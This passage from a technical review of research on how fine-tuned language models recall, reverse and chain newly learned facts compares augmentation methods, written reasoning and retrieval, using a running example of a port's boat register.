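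They did this for 70 relations and eleven open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Every model learned its training examples perfectly, so differences on the remaining subjects can't come from failed memorization. For each relation, they compared the score on those subjects with two measurements taken before fine-tuning. One was recall, the model's accuracy on the original question, such as which continent Paris is in. The other was linear readability, the accuracy of a simple classifier predicting the continent from the model's hidden state at the word "Paris".

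For each possible answer, the classifier could only compute a weighted sum of the numbers in a compressed version of the hidden state. It then chose the answer with the highest sum. It succeeds if a flat boundary in the model's internal space separates places in Europe from places in Asia. A model may have learned a fact without this separation. For example, it may compute the answer only in later layers and after processing the rest of the question.

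Linear readability strongly predicted accuracy on the new relation, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 within each model. Recall had correlations of 0.63 to 0.74, and much of that came from its overlap with readability. Readability's correlation with accuracy was still 0.79 to 0.86 among relations with equal recall, while recall's correlation fell to between 0.40 and 0.58 among relations with equal readability. Readability's correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after controlling together for recall, the number of possible answers, the number of training subjects and how often the subjects occur in a large body of text.

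The models' mistakes also support this conclusion. When a model answered "zebra" for Munich, the researchers converted the answer back to "Asia" and checked whether the classifier had ranked Asia highly for Munich. Of about 37,600 errors, 21.5% matched one of the classifier's top three answers, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled each model's wrong answers among its questions. For the original model's top three answers, the figures were 11.5% and 7.3%. Most of the errors matched neither the classifier's top three answers nor the original model's.

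These experiments test statistical generalization rather than entailment. The training statements don't guarantee that Munich has the same emblem as Paris, so the result doesn't show that linear readability helps a model chain two facts or apply a rule. The result is also a correlation across relations, and no experiment made a relation more readable to see whether generalization improved.

The finding could still matter for a company's records. Suppose a port assigns radio channels by boat type, but its register lists only each boat's channel. A model that already represents luggers and trawlers in separate regions might correctly guess the channel of an unlisted lugger. A model that can recall each boat's type when asked, but doesn't represent the types separately, would be more likely to guess wrong. A recall test would not reveal this difference in advance.

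### Where the explanations differ

Dai and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Mehri and Schütze all find that recall is a poor guide to whether a model can use a fact. Their explanations all depend on the hidden states partway through the network, where a fact must be in a form that the next computation can use, but they disagree about what is missing. Dai and colleagues argue that the useful state exists but is in the wrong layer. Zhang and colleagues argue that the bridge entity's state is sound, but the upper layers have never learned to look up the second fact from it. Mehri and Schütze's results concern how the model organized its knowledge before fine-tuning.

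The existing results don't show which of the first two explanations is right. When copying from a late layer into a middle one produces the right answer, the copy may have put a stored fact where the network can use it, or given the network another pass through layers that can do the lookup. Copies from early layers into middle ones are harder for Zhang and colleagues to explain, but Dai and colleagues don't explain why practice with the second fact matters so much more than practice with the first.

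A single experiment could separate the explanations. Researchers would teach an open model invented facts in several relations, having measured how readable similar relations were before training. Half of the second facts would also appear in trained combinations with other first facts. The researchers would choose the layers for copying on one set of questions and score them on another, and they would give states from unrelated facts exactly the same number of attempts. They would also insert the model's own representation of the correct bridge entity, once in a lower layer and once in an upper one. The explanations lead to different predictions:

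| Main obstacle | Expected result |
|---|---|
| The useful state is in the wrong layer | A fixed copy of the named entity's state helps about equally whether or not the second fact was practised |
| The upper layers can't look up the second fact | Inserting the bridge entity in an upper layer helps only with practised second facts, but inserting it in a lower layer helps with both |
| The model's earlier knowledge has the wrong form | Among equally practised facts, accuracy is higher in the more readable relations, and copying changes little |

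The last prediction extends Mehri and Schütze's finding from likely conclusions to certain ones, which goes beyond what they claim. The obstacles could also occur together. Copying would then recover some of the answers and practice with the second facts would recover others, and the experiment would show how many failures each obstacle accounts for.

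## Training on the consequences as well as the facts

Developers can work out the conclusions beforehand and train the model on those as well as the facts, rather than change the network so that it can use the facts. If the training text includes "The Marrow's owner lives in Port Sele", the model no longer has to combine two facts to name the owner's town.

The deductive closure of a set of facts is every statement that follows from them. In *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024) observe that a model can often derive such statements from a prompt even if it can't produce them from memory. For example, it may not know how old Charlie Chaplin was when he died, but it can work that out if the prompt gives the years of his birth and death. Fine-tuning can then store the conclusion.

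Generated text does not always go as far as a conclusion:

| Added text | Example | Questions it may help with |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "The Marrow belongs to Ines Tarn." | Restatement |
| Reversed text | "Ines Tarn is the Marrow of owner The" | Reversal |
| Text linking several facts | "Ines Tarn, who keeps a lugger called the Marrow, is a resident of Port Sele." | Chaining |
| Derived conclusion | "The Marrow's owner lives in Port Sele." | Any question that someone answered in advance |

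### More versions of the same fact

Paraphrases mainly improve recall. In *Effective LLM Knowledge Learning via Model Generalization*, Zhu, Chen et al. (2025) trained Qwen 2 1.5B on 1,000 invented biographies, using either one document or three paraphrases per person. The model answered recall questions about the people much more accurately after training on the paraphrases. Balesni et al. and Berglund et al. worded every fact in 30 ways, but their models still failed at chaining facts and reversing them.

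A cheaper method produces the variety by damaging the text. Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues (2026), in *KItCAT*, replace some of the input tokens at random but still train the model to predict the original next token:

L = −Σₜ log p(sₜ | s̃₁ … s̃ₜ₋₁)

Here s is the original text and s̃ is the damaged copy. If the original is "Its owner is Ines Tarn", the model might read "Its harvest is" and still have to predict "Ines". The damage differs on each pass through the data, so the model can't rely on one exact string of words.

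On four collections of documents, Mistral-7B-Instruct averaged 13.8% before training, 17.6% after ordinary training and 27.7% after training with random replacements. On documents about 24 invented companies, a version that masks tokens scored 27.6%, about the same as training on ten paraphrases, using 15% of the computation. This reduction may vary, because in another comparison, training on paraphrases totalling nine times the original amount of text scored only 22.4%. The questions cover the content of the documents, and none of the four sets specifically tests chaining. KItCAT therefore improves recall, but there is no evidence yet that it improves inference.

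### Reversed text

Golovneva and colleagues add a reversed copy of every training text. They tried four ways of reversing it:

- Reverse the order of all the tokens.
- Reverse the order of all the words.
- Reverse the words but keep each name intact, so that "Ines Tarn" does not become "Tarn Ines".
- Cut the text into pieces of random length and reverse the order of the pieces, leaving the words within each piece in their normal order.

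On pairs of invented code names, ordinary training gave 0% accuracy on strict reversals. Training on text with the words reversed raised accuracy to 95.8% for two-word names, but only to 2.0% for five-word names. Reversing the text while keeping each name intact gave 100% at every length. Apparently, a model that has learned to produce a name backwards can't easily produce it forwards.

They then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on invented people and descriptions, much as in the original reversal experiment:

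| Order in the training text | Reversed question asks for | Ordinary training | Names kept intact | Random pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Name | 0.0% | 89.7% | 99.0% |
| Description first | Description | 4.0% | 6.0% | 70.0% |

Descriptions are longer than names, and reversing their words scrambles them. Splitting the text into random pieces of up to 25 tokens often keeps a description whole, which would explain the 70.0%.

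These questions are strict reversals of the original text, but the added copy already puts the name after the description. In the next-token table used earlier to explain the reversal curse, training on that copy raises the value needed to answer the reversed question, so the model doesn't have to infer that the relation works both ways.

Reversal also works poorly when a text contains several facts. After training on biographies with six details each, a model could name 99% of the people from all six details but almost none from the birth date alone. In a reversed biography, the name comes after all the details, so the model learns to produce it from the whole set. Reversing each fact in its own sentence would probably work better than reversing a whole record. Reversal needs no second model to generate text, but it doubles the amount of training text and doesn't connect one fact with another.

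### Text that links several facts

EntiGraph, by Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, generates text about how the items in a document relate to one another:

1. A language model reads the document and lists its important people, places, things and ideas.
2. For pairs and groups of three from the list, the model reads the document again and writes about how they are related in it.
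3. Another model trains on all the resulting text.

The researchers used GPT-4 Turbo to generate 455 million tokens of text from 265 articles and short books, which totaled 1.3 million tokens. Training Llama 3 8B on the generated text raised its accuracy on 4,609 four-option questions about the originals from 39.5% to 56.2%. Training on the originals alone lowered its accuracy. Training on paraphrases produced smaller gains, and the researchers stopped generating them at 38 million tokens because more text improved accuracy little.

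Without this training, Llama 3 8B scored 60.4% when a search system put relevant passages in its prompt. EntiGraph therefore gave about 80% of the improvement that the passages did, with no passages in the prompt. Using both methods gave 62.6%.

The questions come from QuALITY, a reading test, and don't separate recall from inference. The model also wrote out its reasoning before answering, so better recall could account for much of the gain. EntiGraph only links items within the same document. If one document named the Marrow's owner and another gave her town, EntiGraph would not write a sentence connecting the two.

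Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPA*, found that a simpler procedure works at least as well. They use seven fixed prompts to rewrite the source text many times. The prompts ask for key concepts, a mind map, implications, probing questions with answers, case studies, a discussion between two readers and a teacher's explanation. None of the tests gives the model the source text:

| Test | Model | Before training | EntiGraph | SPA | What the questions need |
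|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Qwen2.5-7B | 31.3% | – | 91.3% | Recall of a phrase from the passage |
| QuALITY | Llama 3 8B | 39.3% | 56.2% | 57.0% | A mixture |
| MultiHop-RAG | Qwen2.5-7B | 60.9% | 85.4% | 86.6% | Facts from several articles |
| MultiHop-RAG | Llama 3 8B | 73.2% | 84.3% | 88.4% | Facts from several articles |

Only MultiHop-RAG is designed to test chaining, and the untrained models could already answer most of its questions. The gains of 26 and 15 points are still large, but they may come from better recall, because the test doesn't measure whether each model could recall the separate facts.

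SPA and EntiGraph differ by about 37 questions out of 4,609 on QuALITY, and different models generated the two sets of text. SPA's main advantage is that it is simpler and worked with a generator that costs about a fiftieth as much.

The number of samples mattered more than the choice of prompts. On SQuAD, the model scored 58.2% with a few samples per passage, 70.7% with 27, and 91.3% with 3,200. The last score was almost the same as with the passage in the model's prompt, but it took 4,000 times as many tokens as the original passages. Among the single prompts, the one asking for implications did best, at 85.5% compared with 79.0% for key concepts. Since SQuAD tests recall, writing out what follows from a passage seems to help a model remember the passage.

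### Writing out the deductions

Deductive closure training, the method of Akyürek and colleagues, generates conclusions directly and checks them against one another. It can use the same model throughout:

1. Start with a set of statements, called seeds.
2. Prompt the model to write statements that each seed implies and statements that contradict it.
3. Estimate how likely each statement is to be true, and choose the most probable set of true and false labels that is logically consistent.
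4. Fine-tune the model on the statements labeled true.

For a seed and its related statements r₁, r₂, …, the third step chooses the labels T that maximize

c(T) · Πⱼ p(tⱼ | rⱼ)

where tⱼ is the label for statement rⱼ, and c(T) is 1 if the labels are consistent and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model gives a seed a 60% chance of being true but gives something it implies only a 10% chance. Calling the seed true and its consequence false would score 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, but that is inconsistent. Calling both true scores 0.06 and calling both false scores 0.36, so the method rejects the seed as well. When the seeds come from a trusted database, the researchers fix them as true and discard any generated statement that conflicts with them.

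They tested this on Llama 2 7B with false facts from the *MQuAKE* benchmark. In one version, the model first recalled related background knowledge and combined it with the new fact. The table shows accuracy on multi-hop questions after different numbers of edits:

| Method | 10 edits | 100 edits | 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the new facts | 0.7% | 6.7% | 4.1% |
| MEMIT | 11.1% | 1.1% | 0.6% |
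| Deductive closure training | 20.0% | 10.7% | 8.1% |
| The same, with background knowledge as well | 30.0% | 18.9% | 15.4% |

Training on generated conclusions clearly helped, but the best version still missed about 85% of the questions after 1,000 edits. The first column is uncertain because ten edits come with only 30 questions. Although the questions require inference from the edits, the model may have already written down some of the answers for training, so the scores don't separate inference from recall.

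The method's accuracy on reversed questions depends heavily on which implications the generator writes. With a general prompt for implications, accuracy rose from 2.2% to 48.3% on reversed questions about celebrities' parents, but only from 3.7% to 10.7% on those about invented people trained with the name first. The researchers note that a prompt written for reversals could have produced all the test answers. They used a general one to test whether it would produce reversals without asking for them, and it produced only some. They also generated just one layer of implications, so longer chains would be harder still.

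### Facts stated and facts implied

Adding conclusions to the training text may help partly because it makes the model use a fact instead of just repeating it. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (Zhang, Li and Wu, 2024) argues that a model trained on plain statements can complete "The capital city of Andoria is" with "Copperton" because those words occur together, without learning how they are related. After training on such statements, Llama 3 8B gave the trained city practically the same probability after "is not" as after "is".

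They therefore wrote passages that only imply the fact. A version for the boat register might be:

> Tom Reyl wears red. Ines Tarn wears green. Ada Voss wears blue. The owner of the Marrow wears green.

Each person's color applies only within one passage. All three names appear with the Marrow here, so the network can't identify the owner just from which names are present. To predict the last word reliably, it has to recall that Ines Tarn owns the Marrow and then find her color earlier in the text. Ordinary next-token training now rewards the network for using the fact as one step of an inference.

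The dataset had 20 invented countries, each with a capital and an animal for which the capital is famous. Models answered without written reasoning:

| Model | Training text | Recall | Reversal | Two-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Plain statements | 100% | 52.5% | 38.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | Implied facts | 100% | 97.5% | 92.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | Plain statements | 100% | 36.2% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | Implied facts | 97.5% | 95.0% | 91.2% |
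| Gemma 7B | Plain statements | 100% | 49.9% | 36.2% |
| Gemma 7B | Implied facts | 95.0% | 92.5% | 81.2% |

These are among the best results for direct answers that combine two newly taught facts. They also differ from the results for the small symbolic transformer described earlier, which could not use a fact as a second step unless it had been trained to do so. Llama 3 8B could apparently use the animal facts as second steps even though the implied passages used each fact only as a first step.

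These results call for caution because the test covers only 20 chains and seems easier than others. Even after training on plain statements of the facts, Llama 3 8B answered 38.8% of the test's two-hop questions correctly, whereas it did no better than chance on Balesni and colleagues' questions about invented people.

The gain was smaller on recent facts from Wikipedia. Llama 3 8B scored 61.3% on multi-hop questions after training on plain statements and 74.6% after training on implied facts, with recall at about 98% in both cases. Before either kind of training, it already recalled 81.3% of the facts.

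Zhang, Li and Wu also located the shortcut in the network by resetting some layers to their original values and checking which answers the model lost. After training on plain statements, recall depended mainly on the middle layers, while answering multiple-choice questions depended on the lowest third. This suggested a second remedy, which was to train the model, reset the upper two thirds of its layers and train it again on the same text. The reset raises the loss again, so the lower layers have more to learn. Two-hop accuracy on the invented countries rose from 38.8% to 51.2%. Training only the lower layers from the start hardly helped, probably because they then learned the shortcut themselves.

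Later evidence is mixed. KItCAT is based on a similar diagnosis, that models learn surface patterns, and its gains in recall are consistent with this. But when Karmim and colleagues trained small models on statements that left out the friend's name, the benefit did not extend to people whom those statements didn't cover, so indirect text may need to cover every fact that a company wants to use. It is also not yet clear whether the large advantage of implied facts holds when there are thousands of them.

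### How many consequences there are

A company that wants to train on every conclusion soon has a great many to write. Suppose a database has 1,000 entities and 20 relations, and each relation leads from every entity to exactly one other. The number of questions with k hops is then 1,000 × 20ᵏ. The table assumes 15 tokens per statement:

| | Number | Tokens, one wording each | Tokens, 100 wordings each |
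|---|---|---|---|
| Single facts | 20,000 | 300,000 | 30 million |
| Two-hop questions | 400,000 | 6 million | 600 million |
| Three-hop questions | 8,000,000 | 120 million | 12 billion |
| Four-hop questions | 160,000,000 | 2.4 billion | 240 billion |

The last column matters because one wording is rarely enough. Yang, Band and colleagues cite a need for hundreds to thousands of varied examples per fact. Covering two hops in 100 wordings would take somewhat more text than EntiGraph generated for its 265 documents, and covering three hops would take about 26 times as much.

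Real databases usually have fewer chains, because many relations lead to values, such as a birth date or a boat's length, that have no further facts attached. If only five of the 20 relations lead to another entity, there are 100,000 two-hop questions (1,000 × 5 × 20) and 500,000 three-hop questions. The count still grows exponentially, but each extra hop multiplies it by five instead of 20. However, the table also leaves out reversals, intersections and rules, which would add more questions.

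The obvious way to reduce the amount of training text is to sample combinations of facts. *Repair Before Reinforce* (2026) describes training on each individual fact in a knowledge graph, a network of items joined by relations, and then using only 4,500 two-hop paths for reinforcement learning. The paths were chosen first to reach every available item and then to include rare pairs of relations. Sampling saves work only if the model can generalize from the sampled combinations to the others.

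Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, measured how large the sample has to be. They trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch on all the facts about 500 invented people with 20 relations, plus some of the possible questions. It then had to answer the remaining questions directly:

| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions that sufficed | Share of the total | Accuracy | Accuracy with the next smaller sample |
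|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% | 99.9% | – |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% | 94.6% | 4.9% |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% | 100% | 6.3% |

The number of training questions needed grew tenfold with each hop, while the number of possible questions grew twentyfold, so the share needed fell. The researchers tried only a few sample sizes, so the true thresholds may be lower. Even so, one eighth of 16 million questions is a large sample.

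The growth comes mainly from the number of different relation combinations, not the length of the chain. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two positions of a four-hop question, 20,000 training questions were enough. A company could reduce its costs by training only on the combinations its staff ask about. Teaching short chains before long ones also reduced the data needed, while mixing the lengths helped only a little.

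### Stored answers or inference

Such training may add more answers to the model's memory without teaching it to infer anything. The same objection applied to the augmentation by Lampinen and colleagues.

The mathematical model behind EntiGraph makes the same assumption. In it, a language model memorizes the links it has seen and infers nothing. There are V entities, and the source text links each ordered pair with probability λ/V. At each step, the generator picks a pair and looks for a path from one to the other through known links. If there is a path, it adds direct links from the first entity to every later one on the path. For large V, the share of linked pairs ends up near

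λ/V + (1 − ρ)², where ρ is the smallest solution of ρ = exp(λ(ρ − 1))

With 1,000 entities and λ = 2, the source text links 0.2% of the pairs, and the finished training text links about 64%. The model thus gains a lot of usable knowledge without any ability to infer. A more general version of the formula closely fits EntiGraph's measured accuracy as the amount of text grows. The fit is only weak evidence that Llama 3 8B was just memorizing, because a sum of exponential curves can fit many results that rise quickly and then level off.

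Other experiments show that training on combinations of facts can also teach a model to answer questions left out of training. Yao and colleagues' model correctly answered almost all the two-hop questions it had not been trained on. *Do Language Models Robustly Acquire New Knowledge?* (Shah, Ghazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar change in pretrained models, using RANK, a set of artificial knowledge graphs with questions of increasing length. Models fine-tuned only on simple facts failed completely at multi-hop questions. As the training data became more varied, the models changed abruptly from memorizing to answering questions unlike those in their training data.

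An abrupt change would help explain why studies of augmentation disagree. A company that adds a few combined statements may see no benefit and give up, although a wider range of them would have worked. An abrupt change would also mean that a small pilot can't reliably predict the result of a larger one.

The ability to write out reasoning can generalize further. *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (2026) describes training a model on paths of one to three hops in a medical knowledge graph and testing it on unseen questions of two to five hops. Fine-tuning taught the model the facts, and reinforcement learning taught it to combine them by scoring its reasoning against the paths. Because the model learned from reasoning traces, its success doesn't show that it could answer the same questions without writing out its reasoning.

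Someone who only needs correct answers may not care whether the model infers them. If a port's staff ask about owners, towns and vessel classes in combinations of at most two, the set of questions is finite and the answers fit in the training data. A database query can generate these answers without the errors a language model might introduce. But a company that can run the query to create training data can usually also run it when someone asks. Storing the answers in the model makes more sense when it has to work without the database or needs the conclusions as background for other tasks.

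Rules make the set of questions much larger. Whether the Marrow needs two lamps depends on the hour and on whether it is moored, which gives four cases. A bylaw with ten yes-or-no conditions gives 1,024 cases for every boat. If the rule also depends on a speed or a distance, nobody can list every case, so the model has to apply the rule.

### Wrong conclusions and changed facts

Generated training data can also teach errors. If 1% of the 400,000 two-hop statements are wrong, the model trains on 4,000 falsehoods. Yang, Band and colleagues checked some of EntiGraph's output for a few books by hand and found no factual errors, but they warn that a complex research paper might lead to more errors. Tang and colleagues instruct the generator to keep strictly to the source text. Even paraphrasing can alter a fact. To avoid this, Zhu, Chen and colleagues propose changing only the formatting, for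 example by putting the document in quotation marks or adjusting the spacing, though this doesn't add any conclusions drawn from the facts.

In deductive closure training, a consistency check raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy at judging claims true or false from 77.5% to 83.5% when the model generated its own seeds. Asking the model to verify each implication again removed nearly half of the generated statements but left accuracy about the same. Both checks rely on the model's own judgment, so they may miss errors it makes consistently. If the facts are in a database, a query can check any conclusion that has a fixed form.

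Changed facts cause a bigger problem. If Ines Tarn moves from Port Sele to another town, the sentence about her town becomes false, and so do many of the generated statements that relied on it. Some may stay true by coincidence. In the example with 1,000 entities, each two-hop question uses two facts, so the average fact supports 40 two-hop questions (2 × 400,000 / 20,000), as well as 1,200 three-hop questions. Changing a fact about a busy harbor would affect far more questions than average, because many chains of facts include the harbor.

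A company that generates statements from database rows can record which rows each statement came from and replace the affected statements when a row changes. This is harder with EntiGraph or SPA, which mix many facts in free text. Replacing statements in the training data doesn't remove the old ones from the model's weights. The company has to train the model again, and on *MQuAKE*, models trained on a new fact and its consequences still answered most multi-hop questions incorrectly.

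Those edits mostly replace one name with another. Li and Goyal (2025) argue in *Memorization vs. Reasoning* that such substitutions miss much of how facts change in the real world. Their benchmark, Knowledge Update Playground, presents each change through a body of evidence, then tests the model with direct and indirect questions about it. After Ines Tarn moves, a port could test its own model the same way by asking where she lives and where the Marrow's owner lives.

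## Reasoning in writing and supplying facts in the prompt

Augmentation does the reasoning before training and stores the conclusions, which go out of date whenever a fact behind them changes. A model can instead reason when someone asks the question, by writing out its steps, by reading the facts in the prompt, or both. Then, if Ines Tarn moves, the port only has to correct one fact.

### Why writing out the steps helps

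Asked where the Marrow's owner lives, a model fine-tuned on the register can write:

> The Marrow's owner is Ines Tarn. Ines Tarn lives in Port Sele. The answer is Port Sele.

The model recalls both facts in the direction it learned them. Once it has written "Ines Tarn", it can look up her town as it would look up the year Taylor Swift was born. The upper layers don't have to look up the town from a hidden state, the step that failed in the small symbolic transformer.

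Splitting a strict reversal into steps in this way does not help. No stored sentence leads from Ines Tarn to her boat, so the model has no intermediate fact to write down.

Writing before answering can also help a model recall a single fact. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original reasoning. Compared with no reasoning, this raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of factual questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the model was using the extra tokens for computation, as with Greenblatt's counting filler. On the first set, the benefit shrank beyond about 2,000 tokens.

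Real reasoning worked better than filler. To find out why, the researchers listed the facts the model had recalled while reasoning, removed any statement that revealed the answer, and put the list in the prompt with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the benefit of reasoning, measured by how often at least one of several attempts was right. Recalling related facts apparently helps the model recall the answer.

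The same process can also introduce errors. Gekhman and colleagues checked the recalled facts with a search-enabled model and found that reasoning containing an invented fact was substantially more likely to end in a wrong answer. For example, if the model incorrectly writes that Tom Reyl owns the Marrow, it may then recall Tom Reyl's town correctly and still give the wrong answer.

### Why a prompt alone is not enough

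When Dai and colleagues prompted their fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to reason step by step, its chaining score rose from 12.4% to 39.0%, but its intersection score fell from 77.4% to 39.8%. The model recalled 99.6% of the single facts, so it should have scored close to 99% on chaining if it had recalled both facts as reliably when reasoning in writing. Missing "Answer:" labels may account for some of the errors. The model had also trained only on short questions and answers. Balesni and colleagues trained models with worked examples about other people, and those models reasoned well in writing.

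Even models built to reason may not reason in the most useful way. Ma and Hewitt found that telling them to think step by step helped them recall facts, though they don't need this instruction for mathematics or code. Reinforcement learning on recall questions also taught them to retrieve their knowledge better.

Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's written reasoning. Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on medical, common-sense or school mathematics questions. Except in mathematics, the training data gave answers without reasoning. After fine-tuning, all three models did worse than before on the mathematics problems when they wrote out their steps. Accuracy also fell in many of the other combinations, and the small Llama model declined most. In one example, it answered an exam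 question about a man with eye pain by repeating almost the same sentence about his symptoms at every step.

The researchers also cut the reasoning short and asked for the answer at that point. After training on medical or common-sense questions, Llama was generally more likely to give the same answer as it did with its full reasoning, so the later steps had less influence on it. Such a model might write the right facts about Ines Tarn and still answer from an association. The GPT models changed little in this respect. The study shows a risk of fine-tuning on answers without reasoning, but it doesn't measure the effect on chaining invented facts, because none of the models learned any.

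### Training a model to reason over its own facts

Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, tried to teach this kind of reasoning directly. They started from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which could already reason at length, and trained it in three stages:

1. **Learning the facts.** They fine-tuned the model on documents and sample questions about invented categories. They mixed in Gemini's original instruction and reasoning data so that it would not lose those abilities.
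2. **Copying good reasoning.** A separate Gemini model received a few questions with their correct answers and wrote out reasoning as if it were discovering each answer. The researchers discarded any reasoning that ended in a wrong answer and fine-tuned the first model on the rest.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** The model reasoned about 974 further questions, and training made reasoning that led to correct answers more likely.

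The instructions for the second stage reflect the direction in which models store facts. While thinking about an item, the writer may recall only facts whose subject is that item. When thinking about Ines Tarn, for example, it may recall her town, but not the sentence "The Marrow's owner is Ines Tarn." It must also ask itself questions, consider candidates, and sometimes make a mistake and correct it. This stage used only ten questions about the categories.

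The categories were a simplified version of the nonsense hierarchy in which gruds are abmes and abmes are rony. The researchers built two sets of 350 categories, with 7,140 documents for each. The model learned the facts in both sets, but the second and third stages used only one set. The other set tests whether the reasoning transfers to facts the model never practised reasoning about.

In the tests, the model had to list every correct answer to a question. The researchers scored the lists with

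F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of listed answers that are correct and R is the share of correct answers that are listed. Some of the correct answers were in the training text, so F1 mixes recall with inference. The researchers also scored the held-out answers separately and found a similar pattern.

They compared the method with ordinary fine-tuning and with augmentation like that of Lampinen and colleagues. The models trained in these two ways also went through reinforcement learning, but without written reasoning. This control was needed because reinforcement learning can improve factual answers by itself, and here it helped both models considerably. They also tested Gemini without this additional training, giving it the full training text in its prompt.

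| Type of question | Categories used in reasoning training | Categories learned only as facts |
|---|---|---|
| Syllogisms | Reasoning beat augmentation by a wide margin and came close to having the text in the prompt | Reasoning did about as well as before; augmentation did no better than ordinary fine-tuning |
| Reversals with another route to the answer | Reasoning beat augmentation | The same |
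| Strict reversals | Augmentation beat reasoning | Reasoning beat augmentation but stayed far below having the text in the prompt |

The syllogisms show the same benefit as the Marrow example, because the model can write that gruds are abmes, recall that abmes are rony, and combine the two. Augmentation's lead on strict reversals probably came from generated statements that matched the test questions.

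The transfer is the most useful result for a company, because it suggests that a model could learn the skill of reasoning once and then apply it to facts added later. However, the two sets of categories were very similar, with hierarchies of the same shape but new names, and different kinds of property for five of every seven categories. The experiment doesn't show that a model trained on categories could then apply a port's bylaws.

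The comparison with augmentation on the second set is also weaker evidence against augmentation than it seems, because nobody had generated extra statements about those categories for the model to train on. A company could generate them, but it would have to repeat the work for every new batch of facts.

### Reversals by guessing and checking

For strict reversals, the trained model used a method called generate-and-verify. If asked which vessel Ines Tarn owns, a model can go through the boats it remembers and recall each one's owner. It rules out the Heron when it recalls "The Heron's owner is Tom Reyl" and finds the answer when it recalls "The Marrow's owner is Ines Tarn." It recalls each fact in the direction it was trained on, so it never has to reverse one.

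Chaudhry and colleagues tested this on the invented celebrities from the original reversal experiment. Ordinary fine-tuning failed even when the model had 16 attempts at each question. The reasoning model did clearly better, but its accuracy on a single attempt was low, and it still did much worse than a model with the text in its prompt.

In one case, the model correctly identified Dominic Mullins as the record-breaking free-diver who swam with the Kraken, after considering and rejecting 22 other people. In the process, it credited two people with the same mystery series and at first attributed one person's restaurant chain to someone else. A similar mistake about the Kraken could have led to a wrong answer.

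The method can fail in three ways. The model may never think of the right name, may fail to recognize it, or may accept a wrong one first. If g is the chance of proposing the right name, v the chance of recognizing it, f the chance of accepting any one wrong candidate, and n the number of wrong candidates that come first, the chance of success is roughly

g · v · (1 − f)ⁿ

If g and v are both 1 and f is 2%, the model succeeds 64% of the time with 22 wrong candidates, but less than 2% of the time with 200. Guessing and checking might therefore work for a small harbor but not for a national register.

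Models can also have trouble proposing candidates. The researchers added training examples that only asked the model to produce a random name from the dataset, to make sure that the names could come up at all. A company could avoid this difficulty by listing its vessels in the prompt.

Results on real facts are more encouraging. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the passage that led up to it, and as known only if the model could answer both forward and reversed questions about it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without written reasoning they failed to recall 25% to 33%.

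Reasoning recovered between 40% and 65% of the facts that models had stored but could not recall without it, and it helped most with rare facts and reversed questions. The reversed questions were probably not strict reversals, because a fact in Wikipedia is usually connected to many other facts in the training text, and reasoning can use those connections. Facts about the invented celebrities have no such connections.

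### Facts in the prompt

Putting the facts in the prompt removes the need to recall them. Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitHop*, measured how much this helps when models must answer directly. They built chains of real facts from Wikidata, a public database, and tested open models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families on them. To test knowledge stored in the weights, they used only chains in which the model could recall every fact. To test knowledge supplied in the prompt, they gave every item an invented name and mixed in 16 other chains with the same relations.

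On questions that required two facts, the models scored 100% when the facts were in the prompt but only 37% to 64% when they had to recall them from their weights. With four facts, they scored at most 12% from their weights. Accuracy also fell with longer chains when the facts were in the prompt. Kimi, the best of the three models, dropped from 99% with three facts to 81% with four, 58% with five and 29% with six.

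The models did best on six-fact chains when the prompt gave the facts with real names, which let them use both the prompt and their weights. They scored 36% to 71%, compared with 4% to 29% from the prompt alone and 2% to 6% from the weights alone. This is some reason to combine fine-tuning with facts in the prompt, although these models had learned the facts in their original training, not by fine-tuning. Real names might also have helped them rule out implausible answers.

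Supplying the facts in the prompt therefore fixes the problem for short chains of inference, but longer chains still need written reasoning. The two methods work well together because a model that writes out its steps can look up the fact it needs for each step in the prompt.

### Retrieval compared with fine-tuning

A company's records rarely fit in one prompt, so a search program has to select what to include. In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, the program finds passages that resemble the question and places them in the prompt. Oded Ovadia and colleagues compared RAG with fine-tuning in 2024. In early comparisons, which mainly tested recall, retrieval often did as well as fine-tuning or better.

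Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, extended the comparison to questions that should require several facts. They collected Wikipedia text about events in 2024, which was too recent for their models to have seen. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%:

| Model | No new information | Fine-tuned on the articles | Retrieval | Fine-tuned on questions and answers |
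|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 27.6% | 32.0% | 65.4% | 81.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 27.8% | 32.9% | 67.2% | 83.2% |
| Llama 2 7B Instruct | 32.6% | 39.2% | 75.3% | 88.4% |

Fine-tuning on the articles barely helped, but this failure may have little to do with inference. The researchers didn't test whether the models could recall the individual facts, and the training data didn't include the paraphrases that usually improve recall.

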